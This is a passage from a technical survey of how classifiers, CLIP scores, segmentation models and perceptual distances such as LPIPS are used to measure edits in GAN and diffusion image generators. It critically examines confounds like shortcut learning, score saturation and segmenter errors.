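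Both explanations predict a positive number in the same cell, so the table doesn't distinguish between them. Another comparison by Shen and colleagues has the same limitation. They found similar correlations between attributes in the real photographs, in PGGAN's images and in the angles between the directions, and concluded that the generator had learned the correlations from the photographs. But all three results depend on the predictor's scores. If the predictor treats glasses as a sign of age, it will give people with glasses higher age scores in both real and generated images, and directions fitted to those scores will overlap too.

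Removing the overlap does not settle the question either. The team corrects the eyeglasses direction by subtracting the part that points along the age direction:

n_glasses − (n_glasses · n_age) n_age.

In the linear model, moving along this new direction leaves the age score unchanged. If the predictor measures age accurately, the faces no longer age as they gain glasses. But if glasses themselves raise the predicted age, the score can stay level only if another change in the face lowers it. The corrected direction would then add glasses and make people look younger, and the table would show no side effect on age.

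A better approach is to test the classifier without the generator. Researchers could photograph the same people with and without glasses, or paste the same frames onto unedited faces, and see how much the age score rises. They could also cover the eye region in both images of an output pair and score age from the rest of the face. Asking people to judge age is less decisive because they may also take glasses as a sign of age.

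Measures of identity have the same problem. Shen and colleagues used a face recognition network, which converts each face to 256 numbers, and compared the numbers before and after the intervention. On a scale from 0 (same) to 1, PGGAN's eyeglasses direction changed identity by 0.55, compared with 0.53 for age and 0.24 for smile. They remark that people commonly use glasses as a disguise. The measure may therefore show a change of identity where a viewer would see the same person wearing glasses.

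### Attribute Dependency

A direction can also appear to have few side effects just because the researchers moved the code only a little. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2021) introduced Attribute Dependency, which measures side effects relative to the size of the target effect. The paper studied StyleGAN2's style parameters. Each one scales a single channel (feature map) in one generator layer, so changing it is a much narrower intervention than moving the whole code.

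To compute the measure, a researcher moves a latent until the logit of the target attribute t has changed by a chosen amount, then records the change Δl_i in the logit of every other attribute i on the list. The average is

E[ (1/k) Σ_{i≠t} Δl_i / σ_i ],

where k is the number of other attributes and σ_i is the standard deviation of attribute i's logit across many generated images. A value of 0.5 for age would mean that the age logit moved by half its standard deviation. This puts the attributes on a common scale, which the re-scoring table lacks.

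The formula measures side effects only if Δl_i is the absolute change. Suppose an intervention raises the age logit by half a standard deviation and lowers the smile logit by the same amount. With signed changes, the two cancel and the intervention appears to have no side effects. Opposite changes in different faces would cancel too, so one has to take the absolute value for each image and attribute before averaging. As with a distance, random disturbances then no longer cancel, so a control intervention is needed to show how large a score they produce.

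Wu and colleagues found that single style channels changed other attributes less than the directions from GANSpace and InterFaceGAN did. Their comparison is fairer than a plain re-scoring table because a method gains nothing by making weak edits. A parameter that controls one feature map would plausibly have narrower effects than a direction that moves the whole code. InterFaceGAN's directions also carry over any correlations in the predictor's scores.

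The measure covers only the attributes on the list, and averaging can hide a single large side effect. If a direction shifts age by 0.6 standard deviations and leaves 38 other attributes unchanged, the average is 0.015, which looks negligible. Reporting the largest change alongside the average would reveal the shift in age. Wu and colleagues can find the channels for an attribute with a pretrained classifier or with a few example images. If they use a classifier, a different one should measure the effect.

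### CLIP as a matcher and as a classifier

A CelebA classifier is limited to the 40 attributes in its training labels. CLIP, the image–text model, can score any attribute that someone can put into words. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of the same length. Training on captioned images pulls the vectors of matching images and captions together. The simplest readout is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which CLIPScore multiplies by 100:

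CLIPScore(x, t) = 100 · cos(image vector of x, text vector of t).

An image–text match score measures how well an image matches a text as a whole. If the score for "a person wearing glasses" rises after an intervention, the glasses may be the cause, but the score could also rise because the face has become easier to recognise as a person.

CLIP can also act as a zero-shot classifier, which means one that nobody has trained on examples of the attribute. The researcher writes one text for the attribute and another for its absence or opposite, and converts the two cosines c₁ and c₂ to a probability:

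p = e^(s·c₁) / (e^(s·c₁) + e^(s·c₂)).

The scale factor s is about 100 in the released CLIP models, so a lead of 0.01 in cosine similarity gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 0.05 gives more than 99%. The probabilities therefore saturate quickly, and a slightly different second text can greatly change the apparent effect.

In 2023, Haas and colleagues used this kind of score to check directions found with a different classifier. They scored generated faces for an attribute with a CelebA classifier, selected the faces with the highest and lowest scores, and used the average difference between the two groups' latents as the direction. They then measured each direction's effects with CLIP. CLIP was not used to find the directions, so a direction could not score well merely because of the CelebA classifier's mistakes.

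The smile direction raised CLIP's glasses score by 0.29 and its gender score by 0.31, both more than it raised the smile score (0.26). Either many of the smiling faces also acquired glasses, which inspecting the images would show, or the glasses score responds to something else in the edited faces.

Haas and colleagues also removed the overlaps between directions, much as InterFaceGAN does. For the eyeglasses direction, this reduced the change in the age score from 0.68 to 0.13 and the change in the gender score from 0.66 to 0.07, while the change in the glasses score grew slightly, to 0.38. But the change in the hat score grew from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as the change in the glasses score. Correcting the age direction reduced its effect on the glasses score only from 0.40 to 0.38. Each figure is an average over ten runs of 100 images, with standard deviations of at most 0.04 for these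 scores, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The correction removes overlap between attributes as the CelebA classifier defines them, and CLIP evidently defines them differently. A second readout is therefore useful, because scoring the corrected directions with the original classifier might not have revealed the hats.

#### Competition between attributes

*RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of CLIP's behaviour. CLIP learns by picking the right caption for an image from many candidates. The training uses a softmax, which makes the candidates' probabilities add up to one, so one caption's probability can rise only if others fall. But attributes can occur together, as in a face that is old, smiling and wearing glasses. Lu and colleagues argue that this training amplifies dominant attributes and suppresses others that are also present. CLIP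 also summarises the whole image in a single vector, which makes it less sensitive to small details.

Heterogeneous CLIPScore, an earlier attempt to adapt CLIP to single attributes, introduced a new problem by making the score for one attribute depend on which others are listed. Before computing the cosine, it subtracts the average image vector from each image vector, and the average text vector of all listed attributes from each text vector. When Lu and colleagues removed "long hair" from a list of six attributes, the score for "short hair" fell almost to zero. Removing "elder" nearly doubled the score for "young".

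With only two attributes, the dependence is total. If their text vectors are a and b, the average is (a + b)/2, and subtracting it gives

a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2 and b − (a + b)/2 = −(a − b)/2.

These vectors point in opposite directions, so any rise in one score comes with an equal fall in the other. Someone who used this measure on the invented example, with only "eyeglasses" and "old" on the list, would conclude that the direction adds glasses and makes people look younger, however much the faces had visibly aged.

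Lu and colleagues instead give each attribute its own pair of texts, "This is a photo of …" and "This is a photo without …", and convert the two matches to a probability. Glasses are then compared only with the absence of glasses, not with other attributes. CLIP is known to handle negation badly, but the method needs only a rough contrast between the texts. As a check, they measured how much better images matched "young" than "not young". The average fell steadily from babies (0.037) through children and adults to elderly people (−0.027), although the scores for adults varied widely. The method also scores small patches of the image, which helps with details.

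The new score's improvement over plain CLIPScore depends on the test. On CelebA attributes, its accuracy was 79.8%, compared with 79.4% for CLIPScore. The F1 score falls when a classifier misses an attribute or reports one that is absent. The average F1 was only 45 out of 100 for the new score and 44 for CLIPScore, so neither detects these attributes dependably.

The new score better separated images with an attribute from images without it. For local attributes, such as eyeglasses, the gap between the two groups' average scores grew from 1.47 to 2.03 standard deviations. For attributes of the whole image, such as gender, it grew from 0.83 to 1.13. If the scores follow bell curves, a random face without the attribute outscores a random face with it about 8% of the time at a gap of 2.03 and about 21% of the time at a gap of 1.13. The two images in an output pair should be easier to rank than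 two random faces, because they usually show much the same person.

### Treatment effects inside a generator

Some researchers use classifiers to ask whether one attribute causes another within a generator. In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, but a generator can produce both versions of a face. Bose, Monti and Grover (2022), in *Controllable Generative Modeling via Causal Reasoning*, build a framework called CAGE on this idea. If c is the supposed cause, such as gender, and e the supposed effect, such as a moustache, they define the generative average treatment effect as

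τ(c→e) = E[ m_e(do(c = 1)) − m_e(do(c = 0)) ].

Here do(c = 1) means moving the latent so that the face has attribute c, and m_e is an outcome classifier's score for e. The effect τ(c→e) is the average score difference for an output pair, except that it compares the two settings of c. CAGE also calculates the effect in the other direction, τ(e→c), and treats c as the cause if |τ(c→e)| − |τ(e→c)| is positive.

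The outcome classifier can score either the generated image or the latent code. Bose and colleagues allow both, but their algorithm uses the code. The classifier predicts from the code whether the face should have a moustache, and the algorithm doesn't check whether the generated image shows one.

CAGE uses linear classifiers for faces, and applying them to the latent code also undermines its conclusion about cause and effect. Let w_c and w_e be the weight vectors of the classifiers for attributes c and e. A step of length α along the direction for c changes the logit of e by α(w_c · w_e)/‖w_c‖, while a step of the same length along the direction for e changes the logit of c by α(w_c · w_e)/‖w_e‖. The two effects differ only in the denominator, so the attribute with the shorter weight vector will always look like the cause. Measured in logits, the "causal direction" shows which classifier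 has steeper scores, not how the generator works. CAGE uses probabilities, so saturation and the frequency of each attribute also affect the result, but the generated images still don't.

One of Bose and colleagues' own checks is consistent with this concern. They trained a generator on artificial data twice, giving it the input variables in a different order each time, and CAGE found the same causal direction both times. They conclude that a generator can learn a different causal order from the one in its data, but a score that depends mainly on the classifiers would also give the same direction both times.

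Looking at the images can reveal problems that either kind of score would miss. Another experiment used a generator trained on handwritten digits whose thickness determined their brightness, so thinner strokes were dimmer. Making the generated digits thinner opened holes in the strokes and lit up the background, which kept the average brightness about the same. A score for average brightness could not distinguish these damaged digits from clean ones with thin, bright strokes.

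As a control, CAGE repeats the measurement with 100 random directions and checks whether the observed effect stands out. This control can't detect a classifier that confuses two attributes. If an age classifier responds to glasses, a direction that adds glasses will stand out from random directions even if the people in the images look no older.

The framework also illustrates why a correlation between attributes is not enough to predict a side effect. Bose and colleagues report that in CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version of CelebA, smiling is much more common among women than men (32.8% against 14.2%). Their generator reproduces the difference, but CAGE found that neither attribute affected the other. The correlation may be weaker than these figures suggest. The two figures add up to 47%, roughly the share of smiling faces in the whole dataset, so they are probably percentages of all images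 rather than of each gender, and the dataset contains more women than men. Shen and colleagues found smile and gender almost unrelated in the same photographs.

People also judged some of the images, but only for realism. In 231 of 300 judgments on gender and moustaches, they found the image with the changed gender more realistic than the one with the changed moustache. This supports the framework as a guide to making convincing images, which was one of its purposes, but it doesn't show that gender causes moustaches inside the generator.

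### The labels behind the classifiers

All CelebA classifiers inherit the dataset's labels, some of which have no clear right answer. Lu and colleagues considered labels such as "attractive" and "blurry" subjective or ambiguous, and kept only 28 of the 40 for their classification test. Even "young" requires annotators to choose a cutoff, because the label is yes/no and age varies gradually.

Classifier accuracy provides some indirect evidence about how consistent the labels are. Bose and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict CelebA attributes from StyleGAN2's latent codes. The classifiers were 90% accurate for gender and 85% for blond hair, but only 65% for both brown hair and pointy noses. Inconsistent labels would explain the low accuracies, since people can disagree about what counts as a pointy nose. But the generator may also represent these attributes in a way that a linear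 classifier can't capture.

Lu and colleagues also found that tuning CLIP's texts on 1,000 labelled images raised its accuracy on CelebA's labels from 79.8% to 87.5%, and its average F1 score from 45 to 60. CLIP's image network already had the relevant information, so part of the gain probably came from learning where CelebA's annotators draw the line for each attribute. High accuracy on CelebA therefore partly measures agreement with the annotators' conventions.

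Random label errors mostly make a classifier less sensitive. Correlated labels are a more serious problem because they can produce false side effects. If most people with glasses in the training photographs are labelled "not young", a classifier can learn to use glasses as a sign of age. When an intervention adds glasses and changes nothing else, the classifier may then score the output as less young. A good test score on CelebA doesn't rule out this error, because glasses usually predict the "not young" label in those photographs too.

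A second classifier helps only if it didn't learn the same shortcut as the first. Two networks trained on CelebA may agree that a face has aged because both respond to glasses. Correlations differ between datasets, so a classifier trained on other photographs may have different shortcuts. Shen and colleagues, for example, found smile and gender correlated in FFHQ, the more varied dataset on which StyleGAN was trained, but not in CelebA-HQ. The two classifiers will still share any shortcut that comes from a pattern common to both datasets, such as older people wearing glasses more often. To deal with that shortcut, researchers need photographs of the same people with and without glasses, or training data in which glasses are equally common at every age.

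## Segmentation models as readouts

An age classifier returns one number for a whole face, without showing whether it came from the wrinkles or the glasses. A segmentation model labels every pixel, so researchers can lay the labels over the picture and see where the model is wrong. They can also use the labels to measure how much of the picture an object fills, which is useful for scenes, where an intervention may add trees or remove chairs.

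### A label for every pixel

A semantic segmentation model scores every class on its list at each pixel, then assigns the pixel the class with the highest score. It learns this from photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects. A white pixel could belong to a wall, a plate or a cloud, so the scores also depend on the surrounding area.

For each class c, the result is a mask s_c(x) that is 1 at every pixel of that class and 0 elsewhere. Summing the mask's values gives the class's pixel count. In the invented example, the count for "eyeglasses" might rise from 0 to 9,000 pixels, and the mask would show whether those pixels are where glasses belong.

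For *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues used a segmentation model trained on ADE20K, a collection of hand-labelled photographs of scenes. The model has a fixed vocabulary of 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. This vocabulary is much larger than CelebA's 40 attributes, but it has no terms for changes such as "eerie" or "warmer light", which people mentioned when they described changes in their own words.

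### Matching units to classes by overlap

A unit's map is smaller than the image, so Bau and colleagues enlarge it to the same size and mark the pixels where it exceeds a threshold. They then compare the marked area A with the mask S of each class, using the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = E|A ∩ S| / E|A ∪ S|.

The numerator counts the pixels in both areas, the denominator counts those in at least one, and E averages over generated images. Suppose a unit marks 6,000 pixels per image on average, trees cover 8,000, and the two areas share 4,000. Together they cover 10,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.4. The unit gets the name of the class with the highest IoU. For each unit and class, the team used a separate set of images to choose the threshold at which the marked area gave the most information about the mask.

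Even good matches between a unit and an object class are far from perfect. A table unit in a dining-room generator reached an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewing angle. A sofa unit in a living-room generator reached 0.29.

When the team compared the segmenter's labels with people's, they treated a label as confident if its IoU was above 0.05. This threshold is low for classes that fill much of the picture. If a class and a unit's marked area are unrelated and each cover a tenth of the picture, they will overlap on about 1% of it and together cover 19%, for an IoU of 0.053. A "ceiling" label just above the threshold could therefore be a coincidence. A class as small as a lamp would be much harder to match this well by chance.

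### The average causal effect

Overlap doesn't show that a unit produces the object it matches, and an object usually depends on several units. In one layer of the living-room generator, 65 of the 512 units match sofas. Bau and colleagues therefore look for a set of units U that together control a class c. They make two altered versions of each image. In x_a, the units in U are off. In x_i, they are on, at their average activation in places where the class appears. The average causal effect of the set is

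δ = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)],

where E averages over random codes and pixel positions. To compare rare classes with common ones, the team divides by E[s_c(x)], the share of the picture that the class fills in unaltered images.

Here is an invented example for images of 10,000 pixels:

| | Trees | Doors |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in unaltered images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Pixels with the units off | 100 | 10 |
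| Pixels with the units on | 2,500 | 250 |
| Average causal effect δ | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| Normalised effect | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The tree units change ten times as many pixels as the door units, but both effects are 2.4 times the area that the class normally fills. Normalisation also magnifies errors for rare classes. If the segmenter wrongly labels 50 extra pixels when the units are on, the normalised effect rises by 0.05 for trees but by 0.5 for doors.

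This formula compares two interventions with each other and uses the unaltered image only for normalisation. The 2.4 for trees is a gain of 1.5 from switching the units on plus a loss of 0.9 from switching them off. The loss can't exceed 1, because the units can't remove more trees than there are, but the gain can be much larger for a rare class. A set of units that adds many trees when switched on but removes none when switched off could therefore score as well as a set that does add and remove them. Bau and colleagues say that a set causes an object if the object appears when the units are on and disappears when they are off. Reporting the gain and loss separately would show whether both are true.

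There are too many possible sets of 20 units to try them all, so the team gives each unit a weight between 0 and 1. They initialize the weights from the IoU scores, then adjust them by gradient descent to increase the average causal effect, with a penalty on large weights. They keep the 20 units with the largest weights.

The team describes only one segmentation model, so the scoring is apparently circular, with the same model labeling the units, guiding this search and measuring the result. Measuring the effect on new random images guards against units that happened to work on the images used in the search, but not against a mistake that the segmenter makes on every image.

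### Fewer pixels or fewer chairs

Bau and colleagues applied this method to a generator of conference rooms. For each of five object classes, they switched off a set of 20 units out of 512 and measured the share of the class's pixels that disappeared from 1,000 random images. Switching off the units removed most of the pixels for people, curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and less dense but rarely disappeared.

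A pixel count alone would not have revealed that last detail. Suppose a room has eight chairs of 500 pixels each, for a total of 4,000 chair pixels. The total falls to 2,000 if every chair shrinks to half its area, but also if four chairs vanish and the other four stay the same. The object count stays at eight in the first case and falls to four in the second. The first result is evidence against the claim that the units determine whether a room has chairs, while the second partly supports it.

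The two counts can also differ when an intervention adds something. When the team inserted door units into pictures of churches, the generator sometimes produced more door pixels by enlarging an existing door, which raised the pixel count but not the number of doors.

A semantic segmentation model can't easily count objects, because two touching chairs form one area of "chair" and a table leg can split one chair into two areas. Counting objects requires an instance segmentation model, which gives each object its own mask, or a person to count them. Object counts don't capture partial erasure, because a half-erased person counts as either one person or none. It therefore makes sense to report both object count and area.

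Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when it is essential to the type of scene, as chairs are to a conference room. This fits their finding that windows were harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. But they switched off 20 units for every class, to make the comparison equal, and some classes may depend on more units than others. If chairs depend on 60 units and curtains on 15, chairs will be harder to remove even if they are no more essential to the scene.

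In some scenes, ablating the window units left another object, such as a painting, where the window had been. Counting only window pixels would miss this replacement, which appears as an increase in painting pixels. Because the segmentation model has hundreds of classes, researchers can check for such changes by comparing every class's pixel count before and after the intervention. Some changes are unavoidable, though, because each pixel gets only one object label. When 1,000 tree pixels disappear, other classes must gain 1,000 pixels in total, often just because the sky behind the tree is now visible. Label changes outside the area the trees covered are better evidence of a side effect.

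### How the segmenter's labels compare with people's

Bau and colleagues checked the segmenter's labels against human ones for all 512 units in one layer of the living-room generator. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active areas highlighted, and described those areas in one or two words. The units received five to nine labels each, 3,728 in total. The team counted workers as agreeing on a unit if at least half of its labels were the same word.

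| Units | Number |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| People agreed on a word | 201 |
| People agreed, and the segmenter gave a confident label | 154 |
| People agreed, and the segmenter gave the same word | 104 |
| People agreed, but the segmenter had no confident label | 47 |

The segmenter gave the same word as people for about half of the units on which people agreed, and no confident label for almost a quarter. The team describes most of the 50 differing labels as slight shifts in specificity, such as "painting" where people wrote "picture". When other workers rated the labels, most accepted 149 of the segmenter's 154 and all 201 human labels. The result for human labels isn't surprising, because the team had kept only those that several people chose independently.

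Some shifts in label matter more for measuring interventions than for naming units. For example, the segmenter labelled one unit "curtain" where people wrote "window". Either word fairly describes that part of a living room, but the measured effect of switching the unit off could be very different for curtain pixels than for window pixels.

The comparison starts from the units that people agreed on, so it doesn't measure how often the segmenter confidently labels a unit that means nothing to people. It also tests only the names given to units. Nobody counted chairs or outlined trees by hand before and after an intervention, which would directly test the segmenter as a readout.

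#### The letterbox unit

Some of the 47 labels are missing because the segmenter has no class for what the unit responds to. One unit consistently responds to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some images. People can see the bars at once, but the segmenter has no class for them, and no other class overlaps them well enough to give the unit a confident label. If researchers switched this unit off and the bars disappeared, the change could show up in the segmentation only as gains and losses in unrelated classes.

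#### The sofa unit that was also a ceiling unit

Raters rejected the other five labels for a different reason. They had seen only the 20 images that activated a unit most, while the segmenter's label was based on 1,000 images. For one unit, the highlighted areas in the top 20 images were mostly sofas, so raters called it a sofa unit. Over all 1,000 images, the unit was active on ceilings more often, so the segmenter labelled it "ceiling".

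Each label correctly describes the images it was based on. The larger sample is probably the better guide to what happens when researchers switch the unit off, because this affects every image in which the unit is active. Forcing the unit to a very high value may produce effects closer to what the top 20 images show. A caption based on a few striking images can therefore be wrong about the average effect, even if everyone who sees those images agrees with it.

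### Spurious labels on unrealistic images

A segmentation model is trained on photographs, so its labels can be meaningless for images that don't look like photographs. Bau and colleagues found this problem in WGAN-GP, an older model that they used to generate bedrooms. Some of its images were badly distorted, and the segmenter labeled parts of them "sky", "ground" and "building". The overlap method then named some units after these classes.

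To remove such labels, the team used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the overall statistics of a set of generated images differ from those of real photographs. They computed an FID for each unit from the images that activated it most strongly, and ignored units with an FID of 55 or more. This removed the spurious classes, though the team warns that the right cutoff depends on the kind of images.

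The filter works on units and doesn't check the images that an intervention produces. A generator that makes realistic bedrooms may produce a badly distorted image when someone forces 20 of its units to a high value. The segmenter would then label the original image well and the altered one badly, and the difference would look like an effect of the units. FID can't detect this in a single pair because it describes a whole set of images. Researchers can compute FID separately for the altered images, or look at the altered images with the largest effects.

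A segmenter's errors are harder to notice when the wrong label fits the scene. A reader would question "sky" in a bedroom, but a distorted patch mislabeled as "curtain" or "pillow" looks like a plausible result.

### Localised channels in StyleSpace

Wu and colleagues used segmentation to find where in the image each of StyleGAN2's style channels acts. For each channel, they calculated a gradient map, which shows how strongly each part of the image would respond to a tiny change in that channel, and compared the map with a segmentation of the unaltered image. They didn't segment the image again after an intervention, so the segmenter never had to label an image that the intervention might have distorted.

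They did this for 1,000 faces on a grid of 32 by 32 squares. Let M be the squares that belong to one class, such as hair, and let G be the squares with the strongest gradients, with a cutoff that makes G the same size as M. The overlap score is

|G ∩ M| / |M|².

Squaring the size of M gives small regions more weight. If a mouth covers 20 squares and G includes 15 of them, the score is 15/400 = 0.0375. If hair covers 200 squares and G includes 150, G still includes three quarters of the region, but the score is 150/40,000 = 0.00375. Wu and colleagues reason that a large overlap between two small areas indicates precise localisation.

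A channel counted as localised if the same class had the highest score in most of the 1,000 images and the second most frequent top-scoring class came first at most half as often. Of the 6,048 channels that control feature maps in the face generator, 1,871 (31%) met this criterion. More than half of these acted on clothes (35%) or hair (21%). The share of localised channels was lower in the generators of cars (15%) and bedrooms (8%).

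The face generator has another 3,040 style channels in the layers that convert feature maps to colours, and none of them passed the test. Changing these channels changes colour but not shape. The change mainly affects the middle of the main object in the early layers, the whole object in the middle layers, and the entire image in the late layers, where it is also strongest. If a channel tints the entire image, its strongest gradients may fall mostly on hair in one image and on the background in the next, so no class ranks first consistently. A channel that fails the test isn't tied to one region, but it may still change every pixel.

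Segmenting the image before and after wouldn't reveal these colour changes either, since a yellow wall gets the same label as a white one. For colour channels, comparing the average colour of each segmented region before and after would be much more informative.

Locating a channel's effect also doesn't show what the effect is. Among the channels for the ear region, Wu and colleagues found one that controls the ear's shape, one that controls its visibility and one that adds an earring. They had to look at the images to tell these apart. Of the 20 most localised channels for each region, they judged 17 to be meaningful for hair but only 6 for ears. Gradients also describe only the effects of tiny changes, so a large step along a channel may affect regions where the gradient was weak.

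### Open-vocabulary segmenters

Newer segmentation models take the class as text. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) takes a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image. Its training data covered 4 million concepts and included misleading phrases that don't apply to the image. A separate part of the network, the presence head, predicts whether the phrase applies, and the rest locates the matching objects.

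Such a model relaxes two limits of the readout in *GAN Dissection* by letting researchers ask about letterbox bars, though it may not find them, and count chairs as well as chair pixels. But researchers still have to think of each phrase to search for. A fixed vocabulary of 336 classes requires no choice of wording and includes many classes that nobody would have thought to check.

#### Finding objects that are no longer there

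A segmenter that accepts any phrase can return a mask for something that isn't in the image. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, tested this with 1,739 pairs of images that closely resemble output pairs. In each pair, an editing model replaced one object with a similar one, such as an elephant with a giraffe, and left the rest of the scene unchanged. They then prompted language-guided segmenters to mark the original object in both images.

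The measure is the drop in IoU from the first image to the second. A perfect model would score 1, because its mask would match the elephant exactly in the first image and not cover the giraffe at all in the second. On simple descriptions of objects, the widely used LISA-7B scored only 0.28 and the best models about 0.53. The scores were low partly because the models masked objects that were present poorly, but also because they often masked the replacement when given the original object's name.

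An intervention looks weaker than it is when the segmenter mistakes the replacement object for the original. Suppose a latent turns every bus into a taxi, and the segmenter still labels 60% of the former bus pixels as "bus". The measured effect is a 40% reduction, although no buses are left. If another latent replaces the buses with empty road, the measured reduction may be almost 100%, which is correct. The second latent would seem much better at removing buses, although the two differ only in what the generator put in their place.

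Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Concepts*, tested SAM 3 and other models on edits that change an object's surface, surroundings or material. In one image, a suitcase has a giraffe pattern. In others, a skateboarder stands in snow, and a dove is made of crystal. The researchers asked each model for something misleading ("giraffe", "snowboarder" or "living dove") and counted how often it returned a mask anyway:

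| Model | Surface changed | Surroundings changed | Material changed | All edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded SAM 2 | 90.5% | 98.1% | 99.3% | 94.5% |
| SAM 3 | 10.3% | 7.9% | 66.3% | 21.2% |
| SAM 3 with GPT-5.5 checking | 8.1% | 12.0% | 29.2% | 13.5% |

Grounded SAM 2, which combines an object detector with an earlier segmenter, accepted nearly every misleading phrase. SAM 3 was much better except when the material changed. A latent that turns living animals into statues might therefore appear to leave the animals unchanged. Adding a vision-language model as a checker more than halved the error rate for material changes but made errors about surroundings slightly more common.

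These percentages are not typical error rates, because the researchers kept only 4.4% of the edited images they generated and deliberately chose incorrect phrases that were likely to cause errors. But the conditions are similar when a segmentation model is used to measure an intervention. Researchers prompt it for the object they expect the latent to add or remove, and the altered image often contains something that resembles that object.

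#### Naming units and measuring interventions

Open-vocabulary masks can replace human outlines in the overlap method. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, tried this on image classifiers, without any interventions. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and found the combination of concepts that best matched each range. The average overlap was about as good as with human-drawn masks, but the labels often differed. The two kinds of mask gave the same label 86% of the time for the weakest activations and only 56% for the strongest.

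Many of the differences are between near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others are errors, such as when the segmenter labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Some neurons responded to a visual pattern that had no name on either list. La Rosa and Gilpin think segmenters need to improve before they can handle such patterns, so a letterbox unit might still go unlabelled.

The open vocabulary helped more with a classifier of bird species. A segmenter with a fixed list of labels mostly returned general ones such as "bird", and people rated the relevance of the resulting explanations at 2.6 out of 5. When La Rosa and Gilpin supplied species, colours and body parts as concepts, the rating rose to 4.3.

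In February 2025, *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* described the overlap method as unexplored for diffusion models. Two months later, Tinaz and colleagues applied a version of it to Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used one model to list the objects in each generated image, a second to locate them and a third to draw their masks. They named a sparse-autoencoder feature after an object only if the IoU was above 0.5, ten times the cutoff in *GAN Dissection*. They noted that these masks were often less accurate than the ones they could predict from the diffusion model's own late-stage features, so a low IoU may be due to segmentation error.

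Tinaz and colleagues also measured interventions with an open-vocabulary segmenter, CLIPSeg (2022). They tried to confine an object, such as a bee or a book, to one quarter of the picture by strengthening its features there and suppressing them elsewhere. They then used CLIPSeg to score how well each pixel matched the object's name, and checked whether the centre of mass of these scores lay in the intended quarter. Across ten objects and all four quarters, the intervention succeeded 80% of the time when made early in generation, 35% in the middle and 23% at the end.

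The chance level of 25% is a fair baseline even though objects are not equally common in every quarter, because an intervention that does nothing leaves the centre of mass where it was, which matches one of the four targets. The team scored the interventions with a different segmenter from the one that named the features, which reduces the risk of circular scoring. They consider the middle-stage result of 35% comparable to chance. That result would be unremarkable with one image for each of the 40 combinations of object and quarter, but with ten images each it would be clear evidence of an effect.

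CLIPSeg gives every pixel some score, so its output has a centre of mass even when the object is absent. The centre of mass also combines several objects into one position. In one middle-stage example, the intervention turned a tea cup in the target quarter into a book, while the large book that filled most of the scene stayed where it was. The centre of mass would probably remain near the large book, and the test would record a failure. That is correct, since the aim was to have a book only in the target quarter, but it hides the second book that the intervention created there. Separate masks for each book, like those SAM 3 returns, could show both.

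## Perceptual distances as readouts

Researchers often use distances between images to measure side effects because distances register changes that classifiers and segmentation models have no label for, such as a warmer wall colour. But a distance reduces all changes to one number, and each formula weights some kinds of change much more than others.

### Pixel distances

The simplest distance subtracts one image from the other and averages the squared differences over all N pixel values:

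d(x, x') = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i − x'_i)².

Papers often convert it to the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score that is higher for more similar images.

Because the formula treats each pixel separately, the distance it gives can be very different from the difference people see. If a pattern of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. The distance is then as large as it can be, though the pattern looks the same. Blur, by contrast, changes how a picture looks far more than it changes the pixel values, as Zhang, Isola and colleagues noted in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018).

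An intervention can move a head by a few pixels and change little else, so it matters how a metric responds to small shifts between output pairs. Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, trimmed 1, 2, 5 or 10 pixels from every edge of about 2,000 photographs and compared the results with the originals. People can barely see such a change, but PSNR fell sharply after a trim of only a few pixels. Structural similarity (SSIM), an older measure that compares small neighbourhoods instead of single pixels, also fell sharply.

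### LPIPS

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a trained network computes from the two images. Zhang and colleagues used networks that had learned to classify photographs, such as AlexNet and VGG. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the network and keep the feature maps from several layers (five for VGG). Each position p in layer l then has a list of numbers, one for each channel.
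2. Scale every list to length one. Call the results y_lp for image x and y'_lp for image x'.
3. Subtract one list from the other and multiply each channel's difference by a weight from the list w_l.
4. Square and sum the results at each position, average over the N_l positions in the layer, and add up the layers.

As a formula, with ⊙ for multiplication channel by channel, this is

d(x, x') = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (y_lp − y'_lp)‖².

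Suppose a layer has two channels with weights of 1, and their values at one position change from (3, 4) to (4, 3). The scaled lists are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so this position contributes 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the values instead double to (6, 8), the scaled list stays at (0.6, 0.8) and the position contributes 0. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the relative strengths of features at each position, not in their overall strength.

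Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 human judgments to set the weights, and named the dataset BAPPS. Each person saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the original, which took about three seconds. The distortions included noise, blur, compression, colour shifts, slight warping and flaws typical of neural networks. The team kept the patches small so that people would judge low-level appearance and not content, so few of the judgments can have concerned changes like adding glasses to a face.

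People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Before any fitting, the three networks tested matched people's choices 67.0% to 68.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for pixel distance and 50% for guessing. A formula can score above the human figure. If four in five people prefer the same patch, two people picked at random agree 68% of the time, but a formula that always picks the more popular patch matches the choice of 80% of people.

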